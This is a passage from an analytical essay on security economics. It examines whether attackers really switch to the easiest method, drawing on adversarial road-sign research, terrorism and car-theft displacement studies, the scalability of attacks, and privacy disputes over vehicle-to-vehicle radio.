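It also makes Gilmer and colleagues' concession more important than they allowed. Suppose a road crew replaces a fallen sign within a day, but nobody recognizes an adversarial pattern on a sign for a month. The pattern then affects about thirty times as many cars, even though the attacker didn't need it to be subtle. This advantage mostly disappears if the first crash brings investigators to the intersection, so it is greatest for harms that people don't immediately connect with the sign. The concession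 still doesn't justify the focus on imperceptible changes in the papers that Gilmer and colleagues were criticizing, because visible stickers that pass for graffiti may also go unreported for a month.

Stealth can also make an attack selective. *SLAP* (2020) considers an attacker targeting particular vehicles. A permanently altered sign would affect every passing car, and passengers would become suspicious when one car after another failed to stop. A fallen sign is even less selective, since human drivers can't see it either.

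It is unclear whether current patterns go unnoticed. Ma and colleagues showed images to 121 people. Only 21% thought the researchers' pattern contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, but only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life. For an earlier design that included the word "STOP", that figure was 63%, but 68% of people took the design for a real stop sign. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) reports that 80% of participants shown a printed patch from an older attack said they would take over the driving. Participants in both studies were looking at pictures, and a driver passing at speed would probably notice less.

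*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) compared obvious and inconspicuous alterations on printed signs, and the obvious ones succeeded more often. An attacker who wants to fool the classifier without people noticing therefore has to accept a lower success rate.

Requiring stealth can still change which attacks are worth comparing. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) compares attacks on a vehicle and rules out several easier ones once the attacker must also cause a safety-relevant effect and stay unnoticed.

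Much of the disagreement depends on how narrowly people describe the attacker's goal. An attacker has many easy ways to make cars crash, but the pattern may be the only way to make one car misread one sign without anybody noticing. However, a researcher can make any attack look indispensable by describing its goal narrowly enough, and somebody who wants to hurt one particular person has plenty of older methods that involve no road signs. It is therefore fair to expect the researcher to explain who would have the narrow goal and why. Gilmer and colleagues asked for this when they told authors to base their assumptions about attackers on a real system.

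### Research with other aims

Some researchers reply that they were never trying to stop saboteurs. Wiyatno and colleagues compare adversarial examples to optical illusions, which psychologists have long used to study how human vision works. An image that fools a model can similarly show which features the model relies on. Serban and colleagues think very small changes matter mainly for robustness, meaning whether software keeps working when a sensor wears out or conditions shift a little. Because no attacker is involved, it doesn't matter which attacks are easier.

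This reply justifies the research on other grounds, which Gilmer and colleagues explicitly accept, so it neither defeats nor narrows the argument. They criticized papers that claim to improve security. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, went somewhat further and noted that basic research on small changes may later matter for security too.

The reply does limit what a critic can conclude. An easier attack is a reason not to spend money on a defense, but it isn't a reason to stop studying why the software fails. However, if a paper opens by citing car crashes as its motivation, scientific curiosity doesn't answer the objection that an attacker could just knock the sign over.

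### What attackers do in practice

The best evidence on real attackers comes from a different field. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether attackers outside the laboratory use gradients, the mathematics behind most adversarial examples. (A gradient shows which small changes to an input would most affect a model's output.) They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no evidence of a real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

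They then obtained data from a security company that uses machine learning to detect phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the company's detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. When the researchers examined a small number of the others by hand, they found tricks that had been around for decades.

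A 2021 contest in fooling a phishing detector supports the same conclusion. The organizers ranked teams by how few times they queried the detector. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit, and the winners were the last. Which method is better for an attacker therefore depends on whether queries or working time matter more. Academic papers rarely consider this. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

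This is good evidence that phishers use simple tricks and that the tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses anything harder, because the sample contained only pages the detector could not classify confidently. A phishing page that it confidently classified as safe would never have reached the researchers. They acknowledged this uncertainty, answering "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

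The finding also applies poorly to road signs. Phishers want money and can put up another page in minutes if one fails, so crude methods suit them. Someone who wants a car to misread a sign without anyone noticing may get only a few attempts, and there are no recorded cases to show which method such a person would choose.

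## Substitution: whether attackers switch to the easiest method

The most direct way to test the premise that attackers choose the easiest method is to check whether they switch to another method when one becomes harder. Economists call this substitution, and criminologists call it displacement. Researchers can look for it in decades of records on hijackings and car thefts, by checking what offenders did after an airport or a carmaker made one method harder. Nobody has similar records of how saboteurs choose between altering a road sign and knocking it down.

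### The choice an attacker faces

Economists usually start from a rational-choice model. Enders and Sandler (2005), in *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, assume that terrorists weigh costs, risks and benefits, and that they pick the target with the lower expected cost when two targets offer the same expected benefit. "Rational" here means only that people respond predictably when costs and benefits change, so even someone willing to die in the attack can be rational.

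The model can be written as a formula. The value of method *i* to an attacker is

*Uᵢ* = *pᵢGᵢ* − *Cᵢ* − *qᵢFᵢ*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain from success, *C* the cost of the attack, *q* the chance of punishment and *F* how bad the punishment would be. The attacker picks the method with the highest value, unless every method is worth less than *U₀*, the value of not attacking at all.

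The premise that attackers pick the easiest method follows from this only when all the methods have the same expected gain, *pG*. An attacker may still choose a harder target if it is worth much more to them. Enders and Sandler note that even massive increases in security may not deter or deflect an attack on a target that terrorists value highly enough.

People who use the easier-attacks argument often forget *U₀*. Suppose that 1,000 people would gain something from a certain harm, but the only existing method costs 100 units and just five of them value the harm at more than that. Attacks always succeed, and nobody gets caught. If a new method costs 60 units, and 25 people value the harm at more than 60, the original five switch to it and another 20 people attack for the first time. An observer who studied only the original five would see one method replace another and conclude that the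 risk had stayed the same.

If the new method cost 120 instead of 60, nobody in this example would use it, and the easier-attacks argument would be correct. But everyone in the example has the same costs. In practice, a method that is expensive for most people may be the cheapest for someone with unusual skills or access.

Governments can also make nonviolence more attractive. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes models in which a government can make attacks harder, destroy a group's assets or make nonviolent acts easier. Making nonviolent acts easier gives attackers an alternative to every method of attack, so it doesn't simply push them from one method to another.

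### Metal detectors and hijackers

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply over the next three years, but other risks to hijackers had also grown. *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (Landes, 1978), the first economic analysis of the drop, notes that the authorities caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976, and that courts imposed sentences averaging almost 30 years in 1972 to 1974. No hijacker had died in the attempt before the third quarter of 1971, but 7 of the next 68 did. *Testing a Rational Choice Model* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) also found fewer new attempts once metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints made arrest more certain.

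*UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased other kinds of hostage-taking. A study of hijackings alone can't show whether the hijackers gave up or did something else, but this one also covered other attacks.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analyzed quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They predicted the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of all types, then tested whether the numbers shifted when a policy began. They found strong evidence that some types of attack are substitutes, so that one rises when another becomes harder. They also found complements, which tend to rise and fall together, so a policy against one type can also reduce another.

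In Bocchino's University of Alabama article *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, Enders says that attackers replaced hijackings one for one with other complex operations, such as kidnappings, and that the total number of incidents did not change.

The combined figures from studies of airport security are consistent with substitution but don't prove it. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention practices, summarizes a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that pooled five such studies. Hijackings fell by about 6.3 per period (usually a quarter of a year), and other attacks rose by about 6.8. The combined effect was not statistically significant, which fits substitution but also fits a change in total attacks too small for the data to detect. The five studies are also not independent tests, since Enders and Sandler co-wrote three of them and four of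 the five used no data from after 1988. CrimeSolutions warns that the results may not apply to airport security today.

Even a one-for-one switch changes the harm done. Enders and Sandler found that after the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on the buildings fell but assassinations of protected American officials rose. According to a National Science Foundation article, Sandler concluded that attacking people instead of facilities may have meant fewer recorded incidents but greater harm to people. Duchesneau similarly argues in *Airport attacks* that better protection for aircraft moved considerable risk to airports. Closing the easiest route first may therefore push attackers toward a more harmful one, a risk that the usual advice about priorities leaves out.

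Enders and Sandler's 2005 study tested whether better security in rich countries after September 11, 2001 had moved attacks to poor ones, as many people expected. Using incidents from 1968 to 2003, it found no clear evidence of a general shift, partly because rich countries already had relatively few attacks. It did find a shift from Europe and Africa toward the Middle East and Asia, especially for attacks on American targets. Domestic security had protected the United States, but not necessarily Americans abroad.

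### Car thieves and the immobilizer

Car theft allows a cleaner test. An electronic immobilizer stops a car from starting without its key, and the European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) examines thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. Because the rule applied by date of manufacture rather than risk of theft, the researchers could separate the device's effect from the general trend in car crime. Thieves could also switch to the millions of older cars without the device that were still on the road.

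Some thieves switched to older cars, but Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that this offset only a little less than a third of the drop in thefts of cars with immobilizers. They report that theft risk was 72% lower for cars with immobilizers and 26% higher for older cars, a net reduction of 46%.

These percentages are coefficients from a model of the logarithm of the theft rate, and reading such coefficients directly as percentages exaggerates large reductions. The exact equivalents are a 51% reduction, a 30% increase and a 37% net reduction. The raw theft rate is also about half as high with the device, at 1.87 thefts a year per 1,000 cars compared with 3.89 without it. The estimate of the shift to older cars is imprecise. Still, both the coefficients and the exact percentages point to partial switching.

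The results also suggest that professional thieves were more likely than joyriders to switch methods. The device reduced theft about twice as much for the two cheapest classes of car as for the others, and for the most expensive class the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Van Ours and Vollaard connect this to anecdotal evidence from the police that joyriders, and people who just want a ride home after a night out, mostly take cheap cars. Joyriders gain little from a theft, so a small increase in difficulty is enough to deter them. Professionals, who steal cars to sell them or their parts, have more reason to look for another method.

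Thieves could also have changed tactics or turned to a different crime. According to anecdotal evidence, only a minority changed tactics, for instance by breaking into homes to steal the keys. Motorcycle theft had been falling since at least 1995, which suggests few car thieves moved to motorcycles, although van Ours and Vollaard did not examine this further.

Thieves took about ten years to find a technical way around the immobilizer, and the method required considerable preparation and knowledge. A study that ended after five years would have missed it.

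### Displacement across many crimes

Other crimes show a similar pattern. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier. The 102 evaluations that allowed some check for displacement contained 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of these observations. In 27%, crime also fell outside the area or target that the measure was meant to protect, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, adds that when displacement occurs, it tends to be smaller than the gains.

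Diffusion of benefits makes sense if offenders don't know exactly where the protection ends. In the immobilizer study, the last cars built before the device became standard had lower theft rates than other cars without it, perhaps because they looked just like the protected ones.

The 26% figure is the share of observations with evidence of displacement, not the share of prevented crimes that moved elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each observation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, so a small shift counted as much as a large one. It recommends using the numbers only as a general guide. Evaluators can also miss displacement, for example by checking the next street for burglaries when the burglars have turned to fraud.

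A later systematic review, *Displacement of Crime and Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, covered 43 studies of police and other crime-control programs in areas larger than a single hot spot. Larger areas matter because a study of one street corner provides little evidence about offenders who travel across town. The review again found that displacement was not common.

The contrast with the hijacking studies is probably due largely to what offenders would otherwise do. Many burglars and joyriders will commit no crime at all if their usual method is blocked, whereas an organized terrorist group exists to carry out attacks and may consider a kidnapping almost as good as a hijacking. If so, the premise that attackers switch to the next-easiest method is most likely to hold for committed groups with several methods available, and least likely to hold for casual offenders. Applying the one-for-one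 figure from hijackings to teenagers with a new hacking tool would be a mistake, as would applying the 26% from ordinary crime to al Qaeda.

### Why so many easy attacks never happen

Most people have some security weakness that a determined attacker could exploit, yet most get through each year apparently unharmed. If attackers simply took whatever was easy, many more people would be harmed. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) try to explain the gap between vulnerability and harm.

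Security engineers often assume that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. This may be true for one person with one determined enemy. Florêncio and Herley argue that an attacker who goes after everybody at once faces a different problem, because the attack has to be profitable on average across all the people targeted. If *K* is the fixed cost of preparing the attack, *c* the cost per target, *N* the number of targets, *s* the share of attempts that succeed and *g* the gain from each success, then the attack pays only if

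*Nsg* > *K* + *Nc*.

Their example is a bank account that a thief could open by knowing the name of the customer's dog. One dog's name is easy to find out, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

For example, suppose a thief pays $2 to learn the name of each person's dog, one name in 1,000 opens an account, and each opened account yields $500. Trying a million people costs $2 million and brings in $500,000, so the thief loses $1.5 million even though the attack looks trivially easy. A jealous former partner who already knows the dog's name and wants only one account avoids this expense.

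If software reduces the cost of each name to ten cents, the same million attempts cost $100,000, and the thief makes a $400,000 profit, ignoring the cost of the software. No earlier mass attack existed for this one to replace. Past experience would have given little warning, since there would have been almost no dog-name thefts until they became profitable.

Researchers who study whether an attack is technically possible can overlook whether anyone would profit from it. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Zanero (2007) asked what had happened to the worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, that everyone had expected to multiply. He called the academic papers on extremely fast worms "extremely good", but noted that the worms they described had never appeared.

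### Habit, imitation, prestige and ideology

Attackers also choose methods for reasons that a comparison of money, time and risk leaves out, such as habit. Van Ours and Vollaard point out that a car thief starts with a method he already knows, and that learning another takes time and effort. An outsider who ranks methods by difficulty may therefore get the order wrong for a particular thief.

Attackers also copy one another. Dugan and colleagues tested whether hijacking attempts become more likely shortly after earlier attempts, and after a series of successes. Enders attributes cycles in terrorism partly to "copycat" effects. Other attackers learn from a well-publicized success that a method works, and it may attract people who would never have thought of it. An untried method can therefore go unused for years and then become common without becoming any easier.

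Difficulty can even attract attackers if overcoming it brings prestige. Enders and Sandler suggest that when a rich country tries to appear impregnable, it may merely increase what terrorists expect to gain from attacking it. In the model, the extra security then raises *G* as well as *C*, so the number of attacks could rise or fall. This is a problem for the easier-attacks argument, which treats difficulty only as a deterrent.

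Ideology affects which results attackers want. Enders and Sandler date the rise of religious fundamentalist terrorism to late 1979, and report that the share of incidents with deaths or injuries then increased by 17 percentage points. Unlike the fundamentalists, the left-wing groups that dominated terrorism until the 1990s did not use suicide missions. A change in what attackers wanted explains the increase better than violence becoming easier. A particular method can also appeal to a group for its own sake, as biological weapons apparently did to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which pursued them even though it had simpler ways to kill.

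A defender of the rational-choice model can reply that all of these motives fit into the formula. Habit reduces the effort a familiar method takes, imitation raises the expected chance of success, and prestige and ideology are part of the gain. This is fair, but if "gain" includes whatever the attacker happened to care about, then every attacker has chosen the best available method by definition, and the model no longer predicts anything. To make a prediction, an analyst has to say in advance what a particular group values, then check whether it switches methods when a method becomes harder or easier. The hijacking studies did the second step quite well because researchers knew when metal detectors were introduced, but arguments about new technology usually skip both steps.

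### Forecasting from ease

Researchers who warn of a new attack often show that it takes few resources and assume that somebody will use it. The examples of the dog's name and the missing worms are reasons to doubt this assumption. The researcher still has to identify someone who would gain enough from the attack to make it worth carrying out.

Critics make a similar mistake when they conclude from the existence of an easier method that nobody will use the new one. If attackers hardly ever use the easier method, it can't be what keeps them away from the new one. Almost anyone could cause a crash by knocking over a stop sign, but hardly anyone does. Something other than the availability of an easier method must restrain people, such as conscience, fear of arrest or lack of any benefit.

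The critic can turn this into a better argument. If an easy way to cause a harm has existed for decades and almost nobody has used it, then probably few people want to cause that harm, and few would use another method. This argument depends on how many people want the result, so it holds even if the new method is easier. But it applies only when the new method does the same harm to the same victims at a similar risk of arrest. A person who would never push over a sign in full view of the street might behave differently if the attack were invisible, or if one afternoon's work could stop every car in a city.

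## Scale: attacks on vehicle-to-vehicle radio

An attack that is a poor way to harm one person can be the most efficient way to harm fifty thousand. The clearest example is a dispute about vehicle-to-vehicle radio, which the US government proposed in 2017 to require in all new cars and other light vehicles.

The radio was for vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V), the part of vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X) that passes directly between vehicles. Other V2X messages connect vehicles with traffic lights, networks or pedestrians. Under the proposal, a car would broadcast its position, speed and direction ten times a second to every receiver within about 300 meters. Other cars could then warn their drivers of a likely crash, even around corners where cameras cannot see. The messages would not include a name, license plate or vehicle number, but each would carry a digital certificate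 to prove that it came from a genuine device. Anyone who kept receiving the same certificate could recognize the car, so the design gave each car 20 certificates a week and had it switch among them at random every five minutes.

### The safety agency's comparison

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published an analysis of the privacy risks along with the proposal. A section headed "Non-V2V Methods of Tracking" lists ways people could already track a car. They could follow it, put a GPS device on it, or use toll records, phone records, traffic cameras or license plate databases. NHTSA wrote that "under certain scenarios" many of these methods may be cheaper and easier than tracking a car through V2V, and may take less skill.

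NHTSA concluded from this comparison only that the easier methods were "relevant to our assessment of the likelihood" of anyone trying to use V2V for tracking. That is a hedged prediction about attackers. NHTSA thought that linking messages to a particular car was plausible but did not yet know whether it was practical, and it acknowledged that some privacy risk would remain whatever the designers did. It repeated the comparison a few pages later, but began the next sentence with "Nevertheless" and described further research.

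This use of the easier-attacks argument is more careful than most, but the listed methods are for tracking "a motor vehicle target", meaning one car that the tracker has already chosen.

### One car or most cars

Four computer scientists and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, objected in a letter to the government that the older tracking methods do not extend to most of the cars in an area (Reyzin, Lysyanskaya and colleagues, 2017, *Comments on NHTSA Notice of Proposed Rule for FMVSS No. 150*). They wrote that following a car or planting a GPS device takes separate work for each car. A license-plate camera needs a clear line of sight and can watch only a few cars at a time, so it records most cars occasionally rather than continuously. Phone and toll records cover many people, but only people with access to a company's private systems can use them. The closest alternative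 to V2V was the toll transponder, the small radio tag that pays road tolls, but it has a much shorter range and drivers can remove it.

A V2V receiver would need no line of sight and no company's permission, and it could follow many cars at once.

Reyzin and colleagues supported this with a simulation from the government's file on the proposal, in which MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, modeled an urban street grid and a 14-mile highway. With receivers covering only 25% of the urban area, MITRE recovered the full paths of more than 60% of the vehicles. Tracking on the highway was considerably harder. MITRE also concluded that its equipment could not track cars in real time, only reconstruct their paths afterward. Reyzin and colleagues replied that faster software and rented computers would solve that problem, and that MITRE had tried only a few of the available techniques. Nobody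 had tested either view in a real city, because no city yet had large numbers of V2V cars.

The letter's cost estimate is less reliable. It estimates that tens or hundreds of receivers, at $250 to $350 each, could cover a town of 100 square kilometers for thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. This assumes that each receiver picks up cars well beyond the required range. At that range, the letter calculates that each receiver would cover about 0.1 square kilometers, so the town would need 1,000 receivers, costing $250,000 to $350,000. A full circle with a 300-meter radius covers about 0.28 square kilometers, which would lower the total to roughly $90,000 to $125,000 if no circles overlapped. Reyzin and colleagues had reasons to expect a longer range. The proposal set no maximum, and experimenters had picked up Bluetooth signals from phones more than a mile away, although the design range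 was 10 meters.

Their conclusion holds even if they were wrong about the range. They expected the equipment to cost cents per car per year. If the town has 50,000 cars and the equipment lasts five years, the highest figure, $350,000, comes to $1.40 per car per year. Installation and maintenance would add to that, but nobody could follow 50,000 cars for close to that price.

They were less convincing about trackers who want to follow only one car. They argued that V2V would also help a stalker, who could follow a victim without driving visibly behind her. A hidden GPS device already allows that, and it works outside the range of any V2V receiver. The stalker has to reach the car to attach the device, and the victim may find it, so it isn't better in every way. Still, NHTSA's comparison seems broadly right for a single victim.

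Not all privacy groups shared the letter's alarm. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, broadly supported the agency's approach. It also recommended further study of the remaining risk, and its *FPF Comments on NHTSA's V2V Rulemaking* suggested considering encryption or more frequent certificate changes. Reyzin and colleagues also thought a better design was possible, and pointed to decades of research on proving that a message is genuine without revealing who sent it. Both groups therefore treated the exposure as something the designers could still reduce, which is a good reason to study an attack before anybody has used it.

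### Fixed cost and cost per target

The two sides were comparing costs for different numbers of cars. If *F* is the fixed cost of preparing an attack, *c* the cost per target and *n* the number of targets, then

total cost = *F* + *n* · *c*.

Following cars has almost no fixed cost but a high cost per target, and a network of receivers has the reverse. Let *F*₁ and *c*₁ be the costs of the old method and *F*₂ and *c*₂ those of the new one. The two methods cost the same when

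*n* = (*F*₂ − *F*₁) / (*c*₁ − *c*₂).

Suppose the old method costs nothing to set up and 10 units per car, while the new one costs 4,500 units to set up and 1 unit per car. The new method saves 9 units per car, so it breaks even at 4,500 / 9, or 500 cars.

| Cars tracked | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4,501 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 50,000 | 500,000 | 54,500 |

The old method is 450 times cheaper for attacking one car, but the new method is about nine times cheaper for attacking 50,000. The argument that attackers have an easier way therefore holds only for attacks on fewer than 500 cars. An analyst can easily miss this because the number of victims is not one of the five factors in automotive feasibility ratings.

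The break-even point also changes over time. If free software cuts the new method's fixed cost from 4,500 units to 900, the two methods break even at 100 cars. Reyzin and colleagues expected the fixed cost to fall this way with V2V, since companies already sell data about vehicle trips and would have a commercial reason to build the receivers. An attacker who can buy or steal the resulting data from such a company avoids the fixed cost entirely.

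The formula leaves out one advantage of recording every car. A tracker who learns today that a certain car mattered last month can look up where it went if a network was recording at the time, but cannot go back and follow it, however much money they have.

### Who would want to track everybody

A low cost per target matters only if somebody has a use for so many targets. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, who helped to work out why thieves don't collect the names of millions of people's dogs, has studied this question for crimes committed for money. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims adds very little to its cost:

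*C*(2*N*) ≪ 2 · *C*(*N*).

Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* gives phishing as an example of a scalable attack, since sending ten million emails costs hardly more than sending five million. In a non-scalable attack, the cost rises in proportion to the number of victims.

Most types of attack don't scale, which protects most people. An attacker who has to work on each victim separately needs victims who are worth more than average. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley's 2010 paper, points out that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so this attacker ignores nearly everybody. The attacker also has to find the right people. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attempt in 20 has to succeed, the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among the people worth attacking as among the rest, and few such signs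 exist.

Herley concludes that everyone must defend against scalable attacks, and that defenders who need to ignore some attacks should choose from the non-scalable ones. This can reverse the usual advice to fix the easiest attack first, because the easiest attack on one person may take too much work to threaten the public.

V2V tracking only partly fits the definition. Herley excludes attacks that require the attacker to be near the victim, since getting close to a million people costs far more than getting close to one. V2V receivers have to be near the cars, but the cars drive past them, so the cost depends on the size of the area rather than the number of cars. Tracking another thousand cars in the same town costs almost nothing extra, while covering a second town of the same size roughly doubles the cost.

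Herley also observes that scalable attacks are hard to hide, because an attack that reaches millions of people alerts the defenders. This doesn't apply to a receiver that only listens, since drivers would have nothing to notice except the boxes along the road.

Other parts of his work count against the letter. Access to something doesn't guarantee a profit from it. Criminals can steal bank passwords in bulk, but they sell them for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts, because people who can move the money are scarce. Reyzin and colleagues listed blackmail, burglary, stalking, commercial espionage, vehicle repossession and mass surveillance among the likely uses of V2V tracking. In blackmail and burglary, only the tracking scales, because a blackmailer with the movements of 50,000 cars still has to find a secret worth paying for and threaten its owner, and a burglar still has to break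 into each house. The threat is more serious when the tracker wants the records themselves, as in mass surveillance, or when a company can search them automatically for cars to repossess.

Records that are easy to collect can help criminals choose victims, even for crimes that don't scale. Reyzin and colleagues made this point about burglars, who would otherwise have to watch driveways one at a time to learn when a house is empty.

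Herley's rule is explicitly about attackers who want money. Someone hiding from a violent former partner has one determined enemy, who doesn't need to reach anyone else. She can't safely ignore an attack just because it would take too much work to use on the whole town.

### When old methods help the new one

The break-even calculation treats the two methods as alternatives, but a tracker can also use both. Reyzin and colleagues argued that V2V tracking would complement existing license plate tracking. A plate identifies a car but gives only occasional sightings of it, and V2V messages, which don't include the car's identity, would show where it went between those sightings.

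This is a problem for the easier-attacks argument. Its defenders say nobody would bother with the radio because cameras already exist, but if the two methods are complements, the cameras make the radio more useful to a tracker. Enders and Sandler found complements among types of terrorist attack too. Before dismissing a new method because an older one exists, an analyst therefore has to check whether an attacker would choose between them or combine them.

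Whether attack methods complement each other also affects how defenders should spend their money. Blocking one of two complementary methods makes the other less useful, so limiting how long the police or a company may keep license-plate records would also reduce the risk from vehicle-to-vehicle radio.

### Interference with safety messages

The argument is stronger when the harm is to safety rather than privacy. V2V can prevent a crash only if the messages arrive, and an attacker might try to block them with radio interference. *Denial-of-Service Attacks on C-V2X Networks* (Trkulja, Starobinski and Berry, 2020) compared crude and sophisticated attacks of this kind in a simulation of cellular V2X, a newer type of radio than the one the 2017 proposal was based on. In light traffic, the sophisticated attacks were much more effective. With five attackers among ten vehicles, the most sophisticated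 attack let only 10% of messages through. In dense traffic, the crude attack was almost as effective as the sophisticated ones.

"Almost as effective" can be misleading here, because none of the attacks did much damage in dense traffic. Five attackers using the stronger version of the crude attack reduced the message delivery rate by only about 2% on average. The most sophisticated attack did so well in light traffic because five attackers faced only five victims, and it lost that advantage as the number of cars grew. The simulation was also simple, with every car in range of every other. It still supports the argument for busy roads, where an attacker would gain little from the extra skill. Adding cars therefore has the opposite effect here from its effect on tracking, where it makes the elaborate method more worthwhile.

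A more detailed simulation suggests that the attacker may matter less than ordinary congestion on the radio channel. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact...* (Bello, Comert and colleagues, 2026) modeled automated cars that relied on radio messages from traffic lights to know when to stop. With no attacker, 61% of the messages arrived when 10% of the cars were automated and connected, but only 26% arrived when 90% were, because more cars were sharing the channel. A crude attack lowered that 26% to about 18%.

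The effect on safety depended mainly on what a car did after losing the messages. Automated cars that kept driving on their own sensors ran red lights 1.7 times as often under attack, while those that made a controlled stop showed no significant increase. At the same rate of message loss, cars ran red lights about equally often whether congestion or an attacker caused the loss.

Gilmer and colleagues made much the same point about missing stop signs. A car that stays safe without radio messages is protected against congestion and against interference, whether crude or sophisticated. The simulated cars were unusually vulnerable because they had no camera that could read the traffic light. But that is also a reason for carmakers to work on the fallback before they focus on sophisticated attackers.

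But interference can only remove messages. Someone who wants cars to react to a vehicle that isn't there has to get past the certificates, so interference can't substitute for that attack, just as knocking over a stop sign can't substitute for putting up a fake one.

### After the proposal

The government never settled the tracking dispute. It withdrew the proposal in November 2023 because cellular V2X had emerged as an alternative to the older radio and the Federal Communications Commission had reassigned more than half of the reserved frequencies to other uses, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2023). The notice does not give privacy as a reason. Of the 492 comments on the proposal, more than 350 came from individuals, most of whom were worried about cybersecurity, privacy or the health effects of radio waves. Most of the organizations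 that commented supported the requirement.

The industry is now more confident than the agency was. ITS America (2025), a trade association for transportation technology, states that V2X technologies "are not tools for tracking individuals or vehicles". This fairly describes what the designers intend, but Reyzin and colleagues worried about what outsiders could do with the broadcasts. In the same document, ITS America makes the more careful claim that the lack of permanent identifiers significantly limits the risk of somebody tracking a car over a long distance. That is compatible with the agency's view in 2017 that some risk would remain.

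For now, there are few targets. ITS America reports that direct V2X radios are mostly on vehicles owned by government agencies. A receiver network would have the same fixed cost as before but pick up few private cars, so the older methods are probably still cheaper for almost any tracker. This could change if the radios become standard equipment, as ITS America hopes.

Meanwhile, a way to track cars in bulk has appeared in the cloud services that store their data. In December 2024, the industry learned that one such service had left data from about 800,000 Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Skoda electric cars openly accessible on the internet for several months. According to *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026), the data included precise locations and the owners' home addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. Ethical hackers found the leak after a whistleblower's tip, and the company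 fixed it before criminals took advantage.

This leak strengthens the case that V2V adds little. In 2017, Reyzin and colleagues could fairly object that the older methods available to outsiders did not scale. The leak did scale, needed no roadside equipment, and all but included the owners' names and addresses. But it covered only one group of carmakers and lasted only until the company closed it, whereas V2V broadcasts would have continued for as long as the cars were on the road. In Breier and Hou's terms, the leak's dominance was remediable, so using it to dismiss V2V tracking requires assuming that there will always be another leak.

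Some evidence supports that assumption. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined 413 vehicle software flaws reported between 2022 and September 2024. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Your car’s weakest spot may not be in the car*, flaws had shifted from cars' own computers to connected services, and the share in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled compared with the previous decade. McRae (2026), in *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, puts that share at more than a third. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) found a higher share in a different collection, with 321 flaws, or 49.5%, outside the vehicle, including 245 in cloud platforms.

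Nordqvist (2026), in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*, stresses that a reported flaw is not a hacked car, and that the tripling is a change in the mix of flaws, not in a driver's chance of being a victim. The mix also depends on where researchers choose to look. Still, Srijita Basu, one of the Gothenburg researchers, was surprised by how basic some of the weaknesses were, such as passwords unchanged since installation. V2V tracking scaled, unlike following a car, but it took more effort. A cloud service with an unchanged password can be easy to attack and can expose a whole fleet.

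Scale also matters in attacks on the cars themselves. In 2015, researchers got into a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system and interfered with its driving functions, and Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*). Shared parts can spread a flaw even further, because carmakers often buy chips from the same suppliers. Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* argues that taking control of one moving car remains difficult and that the realistic danger is somebody disabling a whole fleet or stealing its data. A person can disable a single bus by slashing its tires, but a government couldn't use that method to stop every bus in a foreign city at once. Carmakers benefit from scale too, because once they know about a flaw, they can use the same connection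 that exposes millions of cars to send them all a repair overnight.

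## Distance and traceability: physical and computer attacks on the power grid

Skeptics of the hacking threat to the power grid usually begin with what has actually caused power cuts. Cris Thomas, a former member of the hacker group L0pht, kept a list of power cuts that news reports blamed on animals, partly to mock official talk of "cyberwar". By January 2017 he had counted more than 1,700 power cuts, mostly caused by squirrels and birds, affecting nearly five million people. By then, hackers had caused two publicly known power cuts, both in Ukraine.

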